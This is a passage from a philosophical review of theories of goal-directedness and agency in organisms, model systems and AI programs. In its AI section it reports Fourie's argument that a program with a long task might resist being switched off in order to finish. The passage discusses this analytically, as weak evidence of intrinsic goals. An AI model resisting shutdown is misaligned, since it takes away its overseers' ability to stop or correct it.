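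This worry may confuse where a goal came from with whose goal it is. People feel hunger because of how their ancestors evolved, but wanting food is still their own goal, and natural selection is not a designer or user who assigned it to them. An evolved regulator can therefore give an organism an intrinsic goal. However, the organisational account can then no longer explain from present organisation alone which goal the organism has.

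### Walsh's ecological account

The philosopher Denis Walsh explains agency in terms of what organisms do, leaving aside their internal organisation. He uses three concepts. A goal is an end state that a system tends to reach and maintain persistently and plastically. A repertoire is the range of responses the system can make. An affordance is something about the system's situation that helps or hinders the pursuit of its goals. An agent responds to its affordances by selecting from its repertoire what its goal requires.

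Glucose can nourish a bacterium. Its chemical structure would be the same if bacteria did not exist, but it is food only for something that can digest it. On Walsh's view, the bacterium swims towards the glucose by hypothetical necessity, because it has to do so to get food in its circumstances. A mechanical explanation describes how its receptors and flagella produce this movement. According to Fulda, the fact that the movement led to food is incidental to the mechanical explanation but essential to an explanation in terms of goals.

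On this account, the salmon's spawning and the tadpole's becoming a frog count as goals because the animals reach these end states despite disturbances. The end states don't have to preserve the individual or its present organisation.

DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint that agency has no research programme applies more directly to Walsh's approach. The agency perspective that Sonia Sultan and colleagues defended in 2022 suggests a reply. Biologists already study how organisms adjust their growth to their surroundings and alter the environments that select them, and on the ecological view this research shows that development directs variation towards useful forms. DiFrisco and Gawne could answer that biologists do this research perfectly well by looking for mechanisms. The disagreement would be easier to settle if biologists used the agency perspective to predict something that others studying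 the same mechanisms had not expected.

It is also hard to tell which systems the ecological account applies to, because its three concepts are defined in terms of one another and none specifies a physical condition for being an agent. Nahas regards this as a drawback that comes with the account's richer explanations, and proposes that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life, meaning that its many activities fit together over its whole life cycle. This would presumably exclude a torpedo, which does only one thing. But an observer would still have to judge when a set of activities amounts to a way of life.

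### Fulda's dilemma

Fulda compares the organisational account with Walsh's by his requirements of causal location and explanatory indispensability. The organisational account places goals in the physical world, as effects that help to maintain the system producing them. But in his view it turns explanation by goals into another kind of causal explanation. We can know that swimming helps to maintain a bacterium without knowing what the bacterium would have done if swimming had not worked. Walsh's account does provide this information, but does not specify what makes a physical system capable of responding in that way. We therefore seem to have to choose between the two requirements.

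Fulda traces the dilemma to two ideas of what makes a concept scientifically respectable. Chemists define oxygen by its internal structure, as the element whose atoms have eight protons. Physicists define viscosity by behaviour, as a fluid's resistance to flowing. They can compare the viscosity of honey and water by how each flows, even though the two consist of different molecules. Some molecular interaction produces the viscosity in each case, but no particular interaction defines it. Organisational theorists define agency by a system's internal structure, as chemists define oxygen, while Walsh defines it by how the system behaves, as physicists define viscosity.

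Fulda sides with Walsh on the definition and keeps closure for another purpose. His solution has two stages:

1. Identify agents by their behaviour, using goals, repertoires and affordances, and explain that behaviour by its goals.
2. Find the physical organisation that makes the behaviour possible, without treating it as part of the definition.

Closure of constraints would be the answer at the second stage for bacteria, but other agents might work differently. Fulda mentions colonies and swarms as possible examples.

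This removes the conflict, because the two accounts are now answers to different questions. It also weakens the link between goals and self-maintenance, since a system that behaved in the right way without closure would still be an agent. The torpedo then becomes a problem again, because it steers persistently and plastically, has at least a small repertoire of turns, and can no longer be excluded for lacking closure. Fulda excludes it because its designers set its goal, but that is a fact about its origin, which is not part of the first stage. He accepts that there will be borderline cases, as there are with viscous fluids. But physicists can measure how strongly a borderline substance resists flowing, and Walsh's three concepts include no comparable measure of whether a goal is the system's own.

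## How little a system needs in order to have goals

Even the simplest bacterium depends on a great many linked reactions, so it is hard to tell which of them it needs in order to have goals. To find out, theorists have designed much simpler systems that would still have a goal of their own, tested the parts of organisms separately, and removed features one at a time from a model of a whole cell. They disagree about where ordinary chemistry ends and goals begin.

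### The autogen

Deacon's autogen is a hypothetical virus that would not need a host. An ordinary virus is a protein shell around a strand of RNA or DNA, and it relies on a cell to make its parts. An autogen would contain catalysts instead. Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe a cycle with these steps:

1. Catalyst A helps to turn raw materials into catalyst B, and B helps to turn other raw materials into A. This is reciprocal catalysis, and it makes both catalysts multiply.
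2. One of the reactions also yields a by-product whose molecules fit together into a shell, much as a crystal grows.
3. The by-product is most concentrated around the catalysts, so a shell is likely to close with some of both catalysts inside.
4. The closed shell keeps out raw materials. Catalysis stops when those inside run out, and the autogen becomes inert.
5. If something breaks the shell where there are more raw materials, the catalysts spill out and start reacting again. They produce more catalysts and more shell molecules until a new shell closes.

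Suppose a shell takes 60 molecules and each turn of the cycle makes one. If the damage leaves 40 of them usable, 20 turns make enough for a repair. If the raw materials last for 80 turns, there will be 120 molecules, enough for two shells. The autogen has then reproduced, provided that each shell closes around both kinds of catalyst.

Without the other, each process would run down. The catalysts would use up their raw materials and drift apart, and the growing shell would use up the loose molecules around it until molecules left it as fast as they joined. In the autogen, catalysis supplies new shell molecules, and the shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart or using up all the raw materials nearby.

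This is why Deacon and García-Valdecasas attribute an end to the autogen but not to a self-organising pattern such as a convection cell in heated oil. If the heat stops and later returns, new convection cells form, but the old ones contribute nothing to them. A broken autogen supplies the catalysts that rebuild it, and a closed one keeps the ability to start again. Every molecule in it may eventually be replaced, and other chemicals might do the same job, so they identify its end with the relation between the two processes. They add that the rebuilding benefits the autogen itself.

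Their account would extend goals well beyond known life, since they think many physical processes could have this organisation. But it excludes molecules that merely copy themselves. Deacon (2021) argues in *How Molecules Became Signs* that such a molecule cannot make an error, because although some variants spread and others do not, only an outside observer would call either result a success. By this standard, the self-copying programs that arose in random code presumably have no goals either.

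In 2021, Deacon called the autogen "as yet physically unrealized". Two years later, he and García-Valdecasas still presented it as something that could exist. Reciprocal catalysis and self-assembling shells are both common in living things, so the difficulty is presumably finding catalysts whose by-product forms a suitable shell.

Froese, Karelin and Ikegami object in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* that an autogen tends to become inert and stays that way until something disturbs it. Organisms, by contrast, can raise and lower their energy use. According to them, Deacon replies that he left out the ability to initiate behaviour to keep the model simple. An inert phase does not seem enough to rule out goals, since bacterial spores can lie dormant for years. But a spore can detect nutrients and end its own dormancy, while an autogen has to wait for something to break it. At best,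 an autogen's goal is to rebuild itself after damage.

Froese and colleagues also object that chemistry fully explains what the autogen does, so its supposed end makes no difference. Their "participation criterion" requires that measurements could in principle distinguish behaviour that has an end from behaviour that does not, and that physical causes do not already explain the difference. In their own theory, they therefore look for the effects of goals in bodily fluctuations that physiology cannot predict.

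An autogen differs measurably from a mixture whose catalysts yield no shell molecules, because only the autogen rebuilds itself. If having a goal consists in having a certain physical organisation, we should expect chemistry to explain this difference too, though Froese and colleagues would raise that as an objection. Their criterion rules out all accounts of this kind in advance, including any that meet Fulda's requirement of causal location.

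### The relocation test

Bourrat and Barron start with existing entities and use a relocation test to judge whether an entity would maintain itself and multiply if someone moved it to a random place in its normal environment. An entity that needs only resources from its surroundings may have goals of its own. If an entity works only in a particular position, it is better to treat it as part of a larger machine and ask whether the machine has goals.

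A human gene by itself does not meet the requirements for having goals. DNA copying needs a starting site, which a gene alone generally lacks, so the cell will not copy the gene unless it lands in a suitable place in a chromosome. Outside the nucleus, the gene would not be repaired, and the cell might destroy it as foreign.

A retrotransposon does better on this test, although it is also just a stretch of DNA. The cell transcribes it into RNA, and enzymes turn the RNA back into DNA and insert the new copy elsewhere in the genome. Some retrotransposons encode these enzymes themselves, so they can persist and multiply within a cell. Others pass only if another retrotransposon supplies the enzymes.

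Many animal cells would survive a move to another part of the body, at least for a time, as single-celled organisms survive a move within their environment. Some would also divide, but a long motor neuron would not. A moved organ usually dies unless a surgeon reconnects it to the blood supply and other systems. Beekeepers routinely move whole bee colonies, which go on growing and reproducing.

Bourrat and Barron claim only that anything that meets their condition is a candidate for having goals. They leave open whether a system must also represent its goal, and they consider no goals except survival and reproduction. They sometimes require an entity to maintain itself and reproduce, and sometimes require reproduction only "where applicable". A mule can maintain itself but is almost always sterile, so whether it meets the condition depends on the wording.

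The result also depends on which environment one chooses. Organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells, seem to be a counterexample because they live outside a body. Bourrat and Barron reply that if the laboratory is the environment, an organoid at a random place in it would die. That is true, but if a bee colony's environment included a lake, a colony placed in the middle of it would die too. Bourrat and Barron accept that the choice of environment is partly arbitrary and compare it to a problem about probability, in which a person's chance of living to 80 depends on whether one classes them with all adults, all smokers or all smokers who run.

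The test is restricted to biology, which excludes the forest fires and clay crystals that some philosophers discuss. Without this restriction, a fire would probably pass, since a spark that lands at random in a dry forest can keep burning and start other fires. A self-copying program placed at random in a soup of code would also pass. The test can help decide which parts of the living world might have goals, but it cannot locate the threshold between chemistry and goals, because it applies only to things that biologists already study.

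### Taking a model cell apart

López-Díaz and Gershenson begin with Hofmeyr's 2021 model, the (F, A)-system. F stands for fabrication, in which a cell follows genetic instructions to make components such as chains of amino acids. A stands for assembly, in which these components become working machinery that can carry out more fabrication. The model therefore has closure of constraints. López-Díaz and Gershenson add machinery for sensing the environment and responding to it, and assign a time scale to each process.

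They then delete relations from the model and ask what the remaining system could do:

| What the system still has | How they interpret it |
| --- | --- |
| Self-fabrication, separate instructions, sensing and response | A basic but robust form of agency |
| Self-fabrication and separate instructions | Autonomy without agency |
| Self-fabrication guided only by the structure of its materials | Autonomy with little ability to revise its own organisation |
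| Two processes that maintain each other, as in an autogen | Possibly the least that autonomy requires |
| Reactions whose products affect later reactions, with no closed loop | No autonomy, although selection can act on them |
| A single reaction | None of these |

The table leaves out a system that keeps traces of its past but does not maintain itself. The autogen-like loop maintains itself but keeps no such traces, so neither system ranks above the other. For this reason, López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that the systems form a ladder or a sequence of evolutionary stages.

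They use these results to distinguish four conditions:

- autonomy, in which a system takes in matter and energy and regenerates the constraints that it depends on;
- goal-directedness, in which its organisation steers it towards states that keep it viable;
- agency, in which it uses an internal organisation of its own making to change how it deals with its surroundings in the light of possible futures;
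- open-endedness, in which it can change what it is able to sense and do, for example by developing a new sense.

A thermostat meets none of these conditions, because its designers fixed what it measures, what it controls and what counts as success. A bacterium that swims towards sugar before it runs out of energy presumably meets at least the first three.

The deletions give a clear reason to separate autonomy from agency, since a system without sensing and response could still make all its own parts. But no deletion separates autonomy from goal-directedness. López-Díaz and Gershenson connect these two through precariousness, arguing that some changes are good or bad for a system that would perish if it stopped maintaining itself. So the threshold for having goals depends on that argument, not on the model. They are also more cautious than Deacon about the autogen, which they consider only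 a candidate for autonomy until someone shows that it regenerates its constraints.

### Measuring the differences

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose six measures for use in experiments. One of them, the semantic closure index, concerns "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal to an effect. In a bacterium, these would include the proteins that link sugar to swimming. Each interpreter gets a weight according to how much the system's viability depends on it, and the index is

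(weight of the working interpreters that the system itself maintains) / (weight of all its interpreters).

Suppose an artificial cell has three working interpreters with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If it maintains the first two and the experimenter supplies the third, the index is 8/10, or 0.8. A thermostat would score 0 because it does not make or repair its own sensor. The score depends on how researchers identify the interpreters and draw the system's boundary, so López-Díaz and Gershenson recommend checking whether the results hold under other reasonable choices.

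Another measure is meant to detect anticipation. Researchers would test whether knowing a system's internal state helps them predict its actions better than knowing only its history and present surroundings. They would then disrupt that internal state and see whether the system became worse at staying viable. Both results matter because an internal state might predict an action without causing it.

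Of the six measures, only the one for open-endedness has been tested, in work that López-Díaz and colleagues reported separately. The other five are proposals, as are the profiles that López-Díaz and Gershenson expect for slime moulds, xenobots and brains. They also expect little sign of agency in the polymer vesicles that Katla and colleagues described in 2025, which are small artificial compartments that grow and reproduce without any biological parts. If the vesicles scored highly, López-Díaz and Gershenson would conclude that the measures were too permissive. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a measure, but it assumes that the vesicles are not agents.

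None of the four conditions requires living material. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a synthetic, non-living system would be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had its own standards of viability and acted in anticipation. They think that current AI systems lack this organisation, however skilled they become, because they do not maintain themselves or produce their own interpreters. This conclusion is about how engineers build machines at present, so it does not rule out agency in future silicon systems.

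### Three verdicts on a virus

On Deacon's account, an ordinary virus presumably has no goal of its own. If its shell breaks outside a cell, nothing in the virus starts to rebuild it. New shells assemble themselves inside a cell, but the cell's machinery makes the pieces.

The relocation test is more favourable to viruses. A virus moved to a random place inside a suitable host cell can often still multiply, much like a retrotransposon, so it is a candidate for having goals relative to that environment, but not relative to the air between two hosts.

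López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that a virus is not autonomous by itself, because it does not regenerate all the constraints it needs to continue. They allow that a virus and its host together can take part in agent-like processes.

The disagreement is mostly about the host's machinery, which counts as a resource, like food, under the relocation test, but as something the virus would have to make for itself under the other accounts. Borrowing working equipment is different from taking in raw materials, but no organism is completely self-sufficient. People, for example, cannot make vitamin C, which some of their enzymes need to work properly. If a system had to regenerate every constraint it depends on to be autonomous, people might not qualify either. A graded measure such as the semantic closure index avoids this result, since a person would presumably score close to 1 and a virus close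 to 0.

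## What biological embodiment constrains

A bacterium needs food, wears out and can die. Facts like these about living bodies might limit which systems can have goals, which goals a system can have, or what an account of goals has to mention. Evidence for one of these limits may not support the others. For example, the need for food helps explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, but it doesn't show that only things that need food can seek anything.

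### The information cost of reaching a goal

Any system that reaches one end from many starting points has to get rid of information, whatever it is made of. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, derives this from the reversibility of the laws of physics, which means that two different beginnings can never lead to exactly the same state of the universe. If a dog always buries its bone in the same place, information about where the bone started must survive somewhere else, such as in the dog's memory or in the heat from its muscles.

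Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that operates a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so all the gas ends up on the left. To do this, it has to record where the molecules were. A blank memory can store these records without using energy, but eventually it fills up, and erasing it for reuse releases heat.

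The standard minimum, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, is *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit erased. (Samengo rounds this to *kT*.) Suppose that a system reaches a single end state from any of 1,000 equally likely starting states. It has to discard

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, *kT* ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the minimum heat is

10 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

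A cell dissipates almost three times as much when it splits one molecule of ATP.

This calculation assumes that the surroundings stay at a constant temperature and that the system erases its record of its starting state each time. A system with unlimited blank memory could postpone this energy use indefinitely. A system with ten equally likely end states instead of one would also need less energy, because it discards only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

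The ball in the bowl also dissipates energy in this way. Friction turns its energy into heat, which carries away the information about where it started, and without friction the ball would never come to rest. If the ball weighs 10 grams and stops a centimetre below its starting point, it releases about a thousandth of a joule, more than 30 million billion times the minimum. Neither this dissipation nor England's bound on replication is evidence of a goal. Samengo disagrees and argues that an observer can attribute a goal to any system whose entropy falls, but that would include a pond freezing on a cold night.

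Samengo says that goal-directed systems, even those that are not alive, need "metabolism" in a broad sense, because they take in order and give off disorder. Nicholson (2018), in *Reconceptualizing the Organism*, uses the word more strictly, to mean the coupling of reactions that release energy by breaking down organic matter with reactions that use energy to build the organism's own molecules. A torpedo has a metabolism only in the broad sense, since its fuel never becomes part of the torpedo. The stricter sense is more useful here because the broad one applies equally to things that never rebuild themselves.

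### Organisms and machines

Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues, in the tradition of Kant, that organisms act on their own behalf and machines do not, because only an organism's parts produce and maintain one another. He relates several other contrasts to this one:

| | Organism | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | Changes constantly | Stays the same unless someone intervenes |
| Construction | The whole exists first and its parts develop within it | The parts exist first and someone assembles them |
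| Division | Can leave two working wholes | Leaves a broken machine |
| Stopping | Destroys it | Leaves it intact |

Experiments on newts in the 1940s illustrate how an organism's parts depend on the whole. Embryos with extra sets of chromosomes had larger cells but fewer of them, and grew to the normal size. The wall of one kidney duct was five to eight cells around in newts with one set of chromosomes and one to three in newts with five sets, but the duct stayed the same size. Development can therefore reach its usual result with unusual materials. This ability alone does not require parts that make one another, since a builder can also make a wall of a given height from larger bricks.

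Nicholson also denies that behaviour can define purposes. In the eighteenth century, the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that swallowed grain and later appeared to excrete it. An examination after his death showed that the droppings were fake and had been in the tail from the start. The duck is a good reason to look inside a system, but it doesn't settle the case of the torpedo, because a torpedo's mechanism does steer it towards a ship.

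Nicholson excludes the torpedo because it continues to exist when someone switches it off. He holds that an organism must stay active to exist, and so takes its activity to aim at its own preservation. This contrast is too sharp as he states it. A human embryo frozen in liquid nitrogen has almost no chemical activity, yet it can resume its development years later. While frozen, it is stable in much the way he says machines are, since nothing it does keeps it intact. He could reply that the embryo has no goals until it thaws, or that its goals depend on what it must do under normal conditions. Either reply would keep the link between goals and activity, but he could no longer distinguish organisms from machines by saying that stopping always destroys an organism.

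Whirlpools and flames constantly replace their material but have no goals, so replacing material isn't enough to give a system a goal either. Nicholson requires a system to organise, produce, maintain and regenerate itself. He accepts that if engineers built such a system from scratch, it would act on its own behalf. He would call it living because of its organisation, regardless of its origin or chemistry.

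### Precariousness

*Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023) reports that the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo and the philosopher Evan Thompson consider a closed network of processes autonomous only if it is also precarious, meaning that the whole system cannot exist if the relations that sustain it fail. Precariousness matters, according to *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), because a precarious system has to do something to remain the same system, whereas a stone does not.

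When a system with closure of constraints is also precarious, its survival depends on its own work. The factory whose machines make one another's parts is not precarious if those parts never wear out, because shutting it down for twenty years changes nothing. If a tenth of the remaining parts fail every year, only about 12 per cent are left after twenty years without repairs, so the factory's work affects whether it survives. This second factory is precarious over years, as a cell is over hours or days, and it contains no living material.

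Taken literally, the condition is too strict, because it requires the whole system to depend on every one of its sustaining relations, but most people who lose a kidney survive. Di Paolo's viability set, introduced in 2006, allows for such losses. It is the set of outside disturbances and internal changes that a system can withstand without disintegrating.

It is harder to show that every goal requires precariousness. A novelist who became indestructible halfway through a book would no longer need food or shelter, but she could still want to finish the book, and she could still fail. A defender might say that she has this goal only because she used to be vulnerable, but then the condition is about a system's past rather than how it is organised now. Precariousness explains why survival matters to a system much better than it explains why anything else does.

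Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, define similar conditions without mentioning cells. They describe an agent as a set of sensors, a rule for choosing actions and the means of carrying them out. The agent is embodied to the extent that its surroundings can change these components, as when a simulated animal needs a certain resource to keep its sight. It is mortal if it can enter a terminal state, which leaves it permanently unable to act.

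Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that embodied, mortal agents need a drive to maintain themselves, and that over long periods this drive favours keeping many options open. They link mortality to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. If each action has a definite result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach any of eight states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If damage leaves it able to reach only two, it has 1 bit, and in a terminal state it has none.

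However, a system can be mortal, and so have something to lose under these definitions, without having the goal of staying alive. For example, a programmer could put an agent in a world with terminal states and have it head straight for one. Organisms generally avoid death because those that did not left fewer descendants, while a simulated agent has to get that tendency from a programmer, learning or simulated selection.

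### Does self-production make goals real?

Some theorists think that goals and meanings have to come from a system that produces itself. *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) discusses a version of this view by Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke. In their version, any mechanism that an outsider installs to give a program meanings will produce results that are arbitrary for the program. A bacterium makes and maintains its own mechanisms, so sugar has a meaning for it because of its metabolism.

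Botelho and colleagues reply that a bacterium follows physical forces as strictly as a program follows instructions, so if the program's meanings exist only in an observer's head, the bacterium's do too. They add that some of what drives an organism, such as electrical and gravitational forces, comes from outside it. In their view, what matters is whether a system sees itself as pursuing goals.

Botelho and colleagues imagine a robot that welds panels to car doors and fits the doors to cars. At first it only follows its program. By observing its own actions, it learns to describe its behaviour as directed towards finished cars, and it then classes a broken welding station as bad for its goals. But they also say that a system can see itself as having goals when it has none. So the robot's description of itself cannot be what makes its goals real.

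Their comparison is a good answer to anyone who denies goals to programs just because programs follow rules, but a weaker answer to the argument from self-production. A bacterium that never finds food will fall apart whether or not anyone is watching, whereas a broken welding station does the robot no damage. Botelho and colleagues could say that falling apart is just another physical change, which only an observer would call bad. Anyone who disagrees must hold that a system's own activity can set a standard for it. Both sides accept the facts about bacteria, so those facts do not settle the disagreement.

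Samengo also thinks that agents exist only for observers, who create them by deciding where a system ends. Considered apart from the demon, the gas seems to aim at the left-hand chamber, but if the system includes the demon's memory, its total entropy stays the same and there is no goal to attribute. But Samengo describes observing as goal-directed too, so if every goal depends on an observer, the observer's goal depends on another observer, and so on without end. Samengo considers whether a brain might observe itself, but is not sure that this explains anything.

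One way to stop the regress is to accept that some goals do not depend on observers. Self-production would help by giving a system a boundary that nobody chose, since a cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. An account that treats goals as intrinsic does not have to mention membranes, but it must explain what makes something a single system regardless of how anyone describes it.

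### Mortal computation

An ordinary program can run on many computers, so it can outlast the one it was written on. In mortal computation, the software cannot be separated from the hardware, so both are lost together. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that animals compute this way and that wanting something depends on doing so.

Kiefer argues that living things use small physical fluctuations to start actions, while digital computers have to suppress them to work. A digital circuit has gaps between its valid voltages, as DNA has between its valid units, so a small change in voltage doesn't affect what the program does next. Kiefer compares a program to a sign in flaming letters. The fire sustains itself, and Kiefer counts it as a minimal form of life, but the message depends only on the shape someone gave the flames.

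Organisms too suppress fluctuations when they correct errors in copying their DNA. The sequence can also survive in a laboratory's records after the organism dies. Kiefer accepts that the genetic code is important but denies that it accounts for all of an organism's motivation. The claim that program and material are inseparable can therefore apply at most to some of what an organism does.

Even there, the fluctuations may not be necessary for a goal. A bacterium's tumbles are random partly because of molecular fluctuations in the system that controls its flagella. If a biologist could replace that randomness with a fixed list of numbers that had the same statistics, the bacterium would still drift towards sugar, feed and rebuild itself, and it is hard to see why it would have lost its goal. Kiefer also points out that getting variety from physical noise takes fewer resources than calculating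 random numbers. That gives organisms a reason to use noise, but it doesn't show that goals require it.

Kiefer's second argument is about changing one's goals. A program that maximises a reward might find a way to rewrite its reward function, but it would use the present function to decide whether to do so. People can change their habits and even some innate fears, but a person who decides to overcome a fear also decides based on what they want at the time. The difference may be that people have many wants, none of which is a fixed standard for all the others. Kiefer argues that distributing a program's objective among many parts would not be enough, because the program's basic rules would still be fixed. But the laws of chemistry that govern brains are also fixed, so the argument needs a further reason why one kind of fixed rule prevents real wanting and the other does not.

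Mortal computation does not require cells. Kiefer mentions attempts to build analogue hardware that computes with its own thermal noise, and such hardware would have the feature Kiefer considers essential. Kiefer also co-wrote the paper by Christov-Moore and colleagues, whose definition of mortality covers simulated agents. The two positions are compatible because a simulated agent could be mortal by that definition without wanting to live.

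### Goals that arise from habits

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama look for goals in habits of perception and action, one level above metabolism. A habit maintains itself because using it strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They think one habit alone is more like a parasite than a subject. But an animal has many habits that depend on one another, and its actions can strengthen or weaken this network. Maintaining the network is the animal's most general behavioural goal, and its more specific goals contribute to it.

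Barandiaran and Rama describe goals with the mathematical idea of an attractor, a state that a system tends towards from a range of starting points, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If every attractor were a goal, nothing could fail, because wherever a system ended up would be its goal, and the main goal of every organism would be to die. They therefore treat goals as temporary attractors that an agent's own organisation sets up and that change once the agent reaches them. They picture a ball on an elastic sheet whose slopes shift as the ball moves. The agent in this picture is the organisation that shapes the sheet, not the ball.

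Goals also form part of larger goals. For example, someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass needs both the drink and the glass. The drink might be in the fridge, the pantry, a shop or a café, so failing to find it in one place is a reason to try another. If none of them has it, the person has to give up the ginger ale and find another way to serve the larger goal, such as feeling at ease with friends.

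Barandiaran and Rama require three things of goal-directed behaviour:

1. The goal shapes the behaviour from the start. Someone who happens to find a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to find it, but does bend down in order to pick it up.
2. The system can adjust to disturbances and use other means if something blocks its way.
3. The outcome makes a difference to what the system does next. After a success it moves on to something else, and after a failure it tries again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or gives up and turns to another goal.

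The third requirement goes further than the second, which covers persistence and plasticity. For Barandiaran and Rama, success has to lead back into the network of activities that makes up the agent. A faulty washing machine that keeps repeating the same program does not meet this requirement. Stopping at the right time is not enough either, because a robot that halts after finishing its task may only have reached the end of its instructions.

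### The A-not-B error

Barandiaran and Rama test these requirements on a mistake that infants between about 8 and 12 months old often make. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds of this, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant looks for it at A.

Following the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, Barandiaran and Rama attribute the error to a conflict between two tendencies. Repeated reaching has built up a habit of going to A, while a short-term memory of seeing the toy hidden draws the infant to B. In an invented example, the habit pulls towards A with a strength of 4.5, while the memory's pull towards B starts at 10 and halves every two seconds. The infant would go to B if allowed to move at once, but after three seconds the pull towards B has fallen to 3.5, so the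 infant goes to A. If an older infant's memory halves in strength only every four seconds, the pull towards B is still 5.9 after three seconds and stays above 4.5 for nearly five.

Experimental results broadly fit the simple model. More rounds at A make the error more common, and older infants make it only after longer delays. However, the model does not explain why the error disappears again when the delay is very long.

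The case raises the problem of the decoy in a new form. An infant who reaches for A repeats the habit without finding the toy, so we need evidence that the toy was the goal. The best evidence is that infants look at the people around them more often just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find something. They also change direction if the experimenter moves the hiding place while they are on their way.

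This evidence is incomplete. Barandiaran and Rama found no study of how infants deal with obstacles in this task, so they rely on research about slopes and stairs. They also found little published work on what infants do immediately after the error if the experimenter doesn't start again. Some psychologists told them that infants sometimes go straight from A to B. A proper study of this would be valuable, because we would expect infants to go on to B if the toy is their goal.

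An infant's body limits which goals it can pursue. In the A-not-B error, an infant searches for a toy at A after seeing it hidden at B. Younger babies do not make this error because they cannot yet reach either hiding place. Infants who can reach make it less often when they stand during the search at B than when they sit. An explanation based only on the infant's wish for the toy would not predict this difference. An account of goals in behaviour therefore has to describe how perception, memory and movement work together in a particular body. That body need not be alive, because a robot's posture could also affect its reaching.

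Barandiaran and Rama's account partly separates goals from metabolism. On their account, a habit can be good for a way of life but bad for the body, as smoking may be for someone whose friendships revolve around it. The network of habits still depends on a living body, but it need not have that body's survival as a goal. They do not try to explain how the body's needs shape the goals of behaviour, so they leave open how complete the separation is.

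However, the account keeps the idea of self-maintenance and applies it to behaviour instead of cells. A network of habits is precarious because habits fade without use. This helps explain why people care about things that do nothing for their survival, but someone who drowns while rescuing a stranger loses their habits along with their life. A bacterium has a metabolism but no nervous system or muscles, and apparently no network of habits. If its swimming towards sugar serves a goal of its own, that goal must have some other source.

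## Whether artificial systems meet the proposed conditions

Some computer programs can now work towards an end for a long time without further instructions, but none of them eats, grows or replaces its own worn-out parts. This makes them a useful test case for whether goals depend on life. Philosophers and biologists have reached opposite conclusions about whether these programs have goals.

### Jaeger's argument from self-manufacture

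Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no algorithm has goals of its own:

1. A system can set its own goals only if it manufactures itself, as a cell does when it makes its own enzymes and membrane.
2. Algorithms do not manufacture themselves. People supply their instructions, their data and the computers that run them.
3. An algorithm's goals therefore always come from outside, and it always acts on someone else's behalf.

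He applies this to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. He thinks that however varied a model's output is, the model is still doing the one task people gave it, finding patterns in text and continuing them.

The first premise comes from the organisational account, and both are hard to reconcile with goals that do not preserve the individual. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives or others of the same species, but accepts that this does not explain human suicide.

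The second premise is true of present AI systems, but Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-manufacture, as von Neumann's cellular automaton did. He doubts that such a program would be alive, because computers keep software separate from hardware. A simulated cell might make simulated enzymes, but it would not make the chips it runs on.

A simulated cell is a difficult case because the patterns stored in the chip are physical, and one stored pattern can restore another. The simulation does not make the chip, but organisms do not make everything they depend on either. The difference between a simulated cell and a real one might therefore be one of degree, though a very large one.

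### Can an imposed goal become a system's own?

The conclusion also assumes that a goal imposed from outside never becomes the system's own. Shepherds bred border collies to herd sheep, yet a collie that circles a flock seems to have the goal of keeping it together, and it may try to herd children when nobody wants it to. Jaeger could reply that the collie is alive and so already has goals to which herding can be added. But then the argument depends entirely on self-manufacture, and the origin of the goal is irrelevant.

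Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, agrees with Jaeger that the ends of AI systems come from outside, through design, training and deployment. Fourie uses Aristotle's hypothetical necessity to explain why such systems might still protect themselves. A program with a months-long task has to keep running to finish it, whatever the task is, so it might resist being switched off even though survival is not its basic goal. For Jaeger, an organism, by contrast, pursues other things in order to survive. Resistance to being switched off is therefore weak evidence that a program has an intrinsic goal.

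Fourie also accepts that some goal-like behaviour arises by chance from a combination of training, users' requests and the surroundings. Nobody imposed that behaviour, so Jaeger's "always" is too strong. But this does not show that the behaviour serves a goal of the system's own, since nobody imposes a river's course either, and a river has no goals.

The slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* describe a test from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini for when a thing's behaviour belongs to someone else. A thing has no mental states if another being's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. This excludes a marionette, because the puppeteer has each movement in mind, but not AI systems whose designers had no beliefs about their particular outputs. A torpedo also passes, since nobody in the navy has beliefs about each of its turns.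 Passing the test therefore removes one reason to deny that a system has its own goals, but gives no reason to think that it does.

### Can a program pick out what is relevant?

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, have a further argument, about what an organism must do before it can solve a problem. Denis Walsh, who developed the ecological account of agency, is one of the co-authors. They point out that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, has to drill its way through water as if through syrup. A porpoise hardly notices this thickness, but it needs a streamlined body to move efficiently. The same water therefore presents them with different problems. The argument is roughly this:

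1. An organism's surroundings have indefinitely many features, and few of its problems are well defined. It has to pick out what is relevant before it can apply any rules.
2. What is relevant depends on the organism's goals, its possible actions and its affordances, and these continually shape one another.
3. An algorithm operates within a fixed system of symbols and rules, in which every problem is already well defined.
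4. No algorithm can therefore completely capture how an organism picks out what is relevant.

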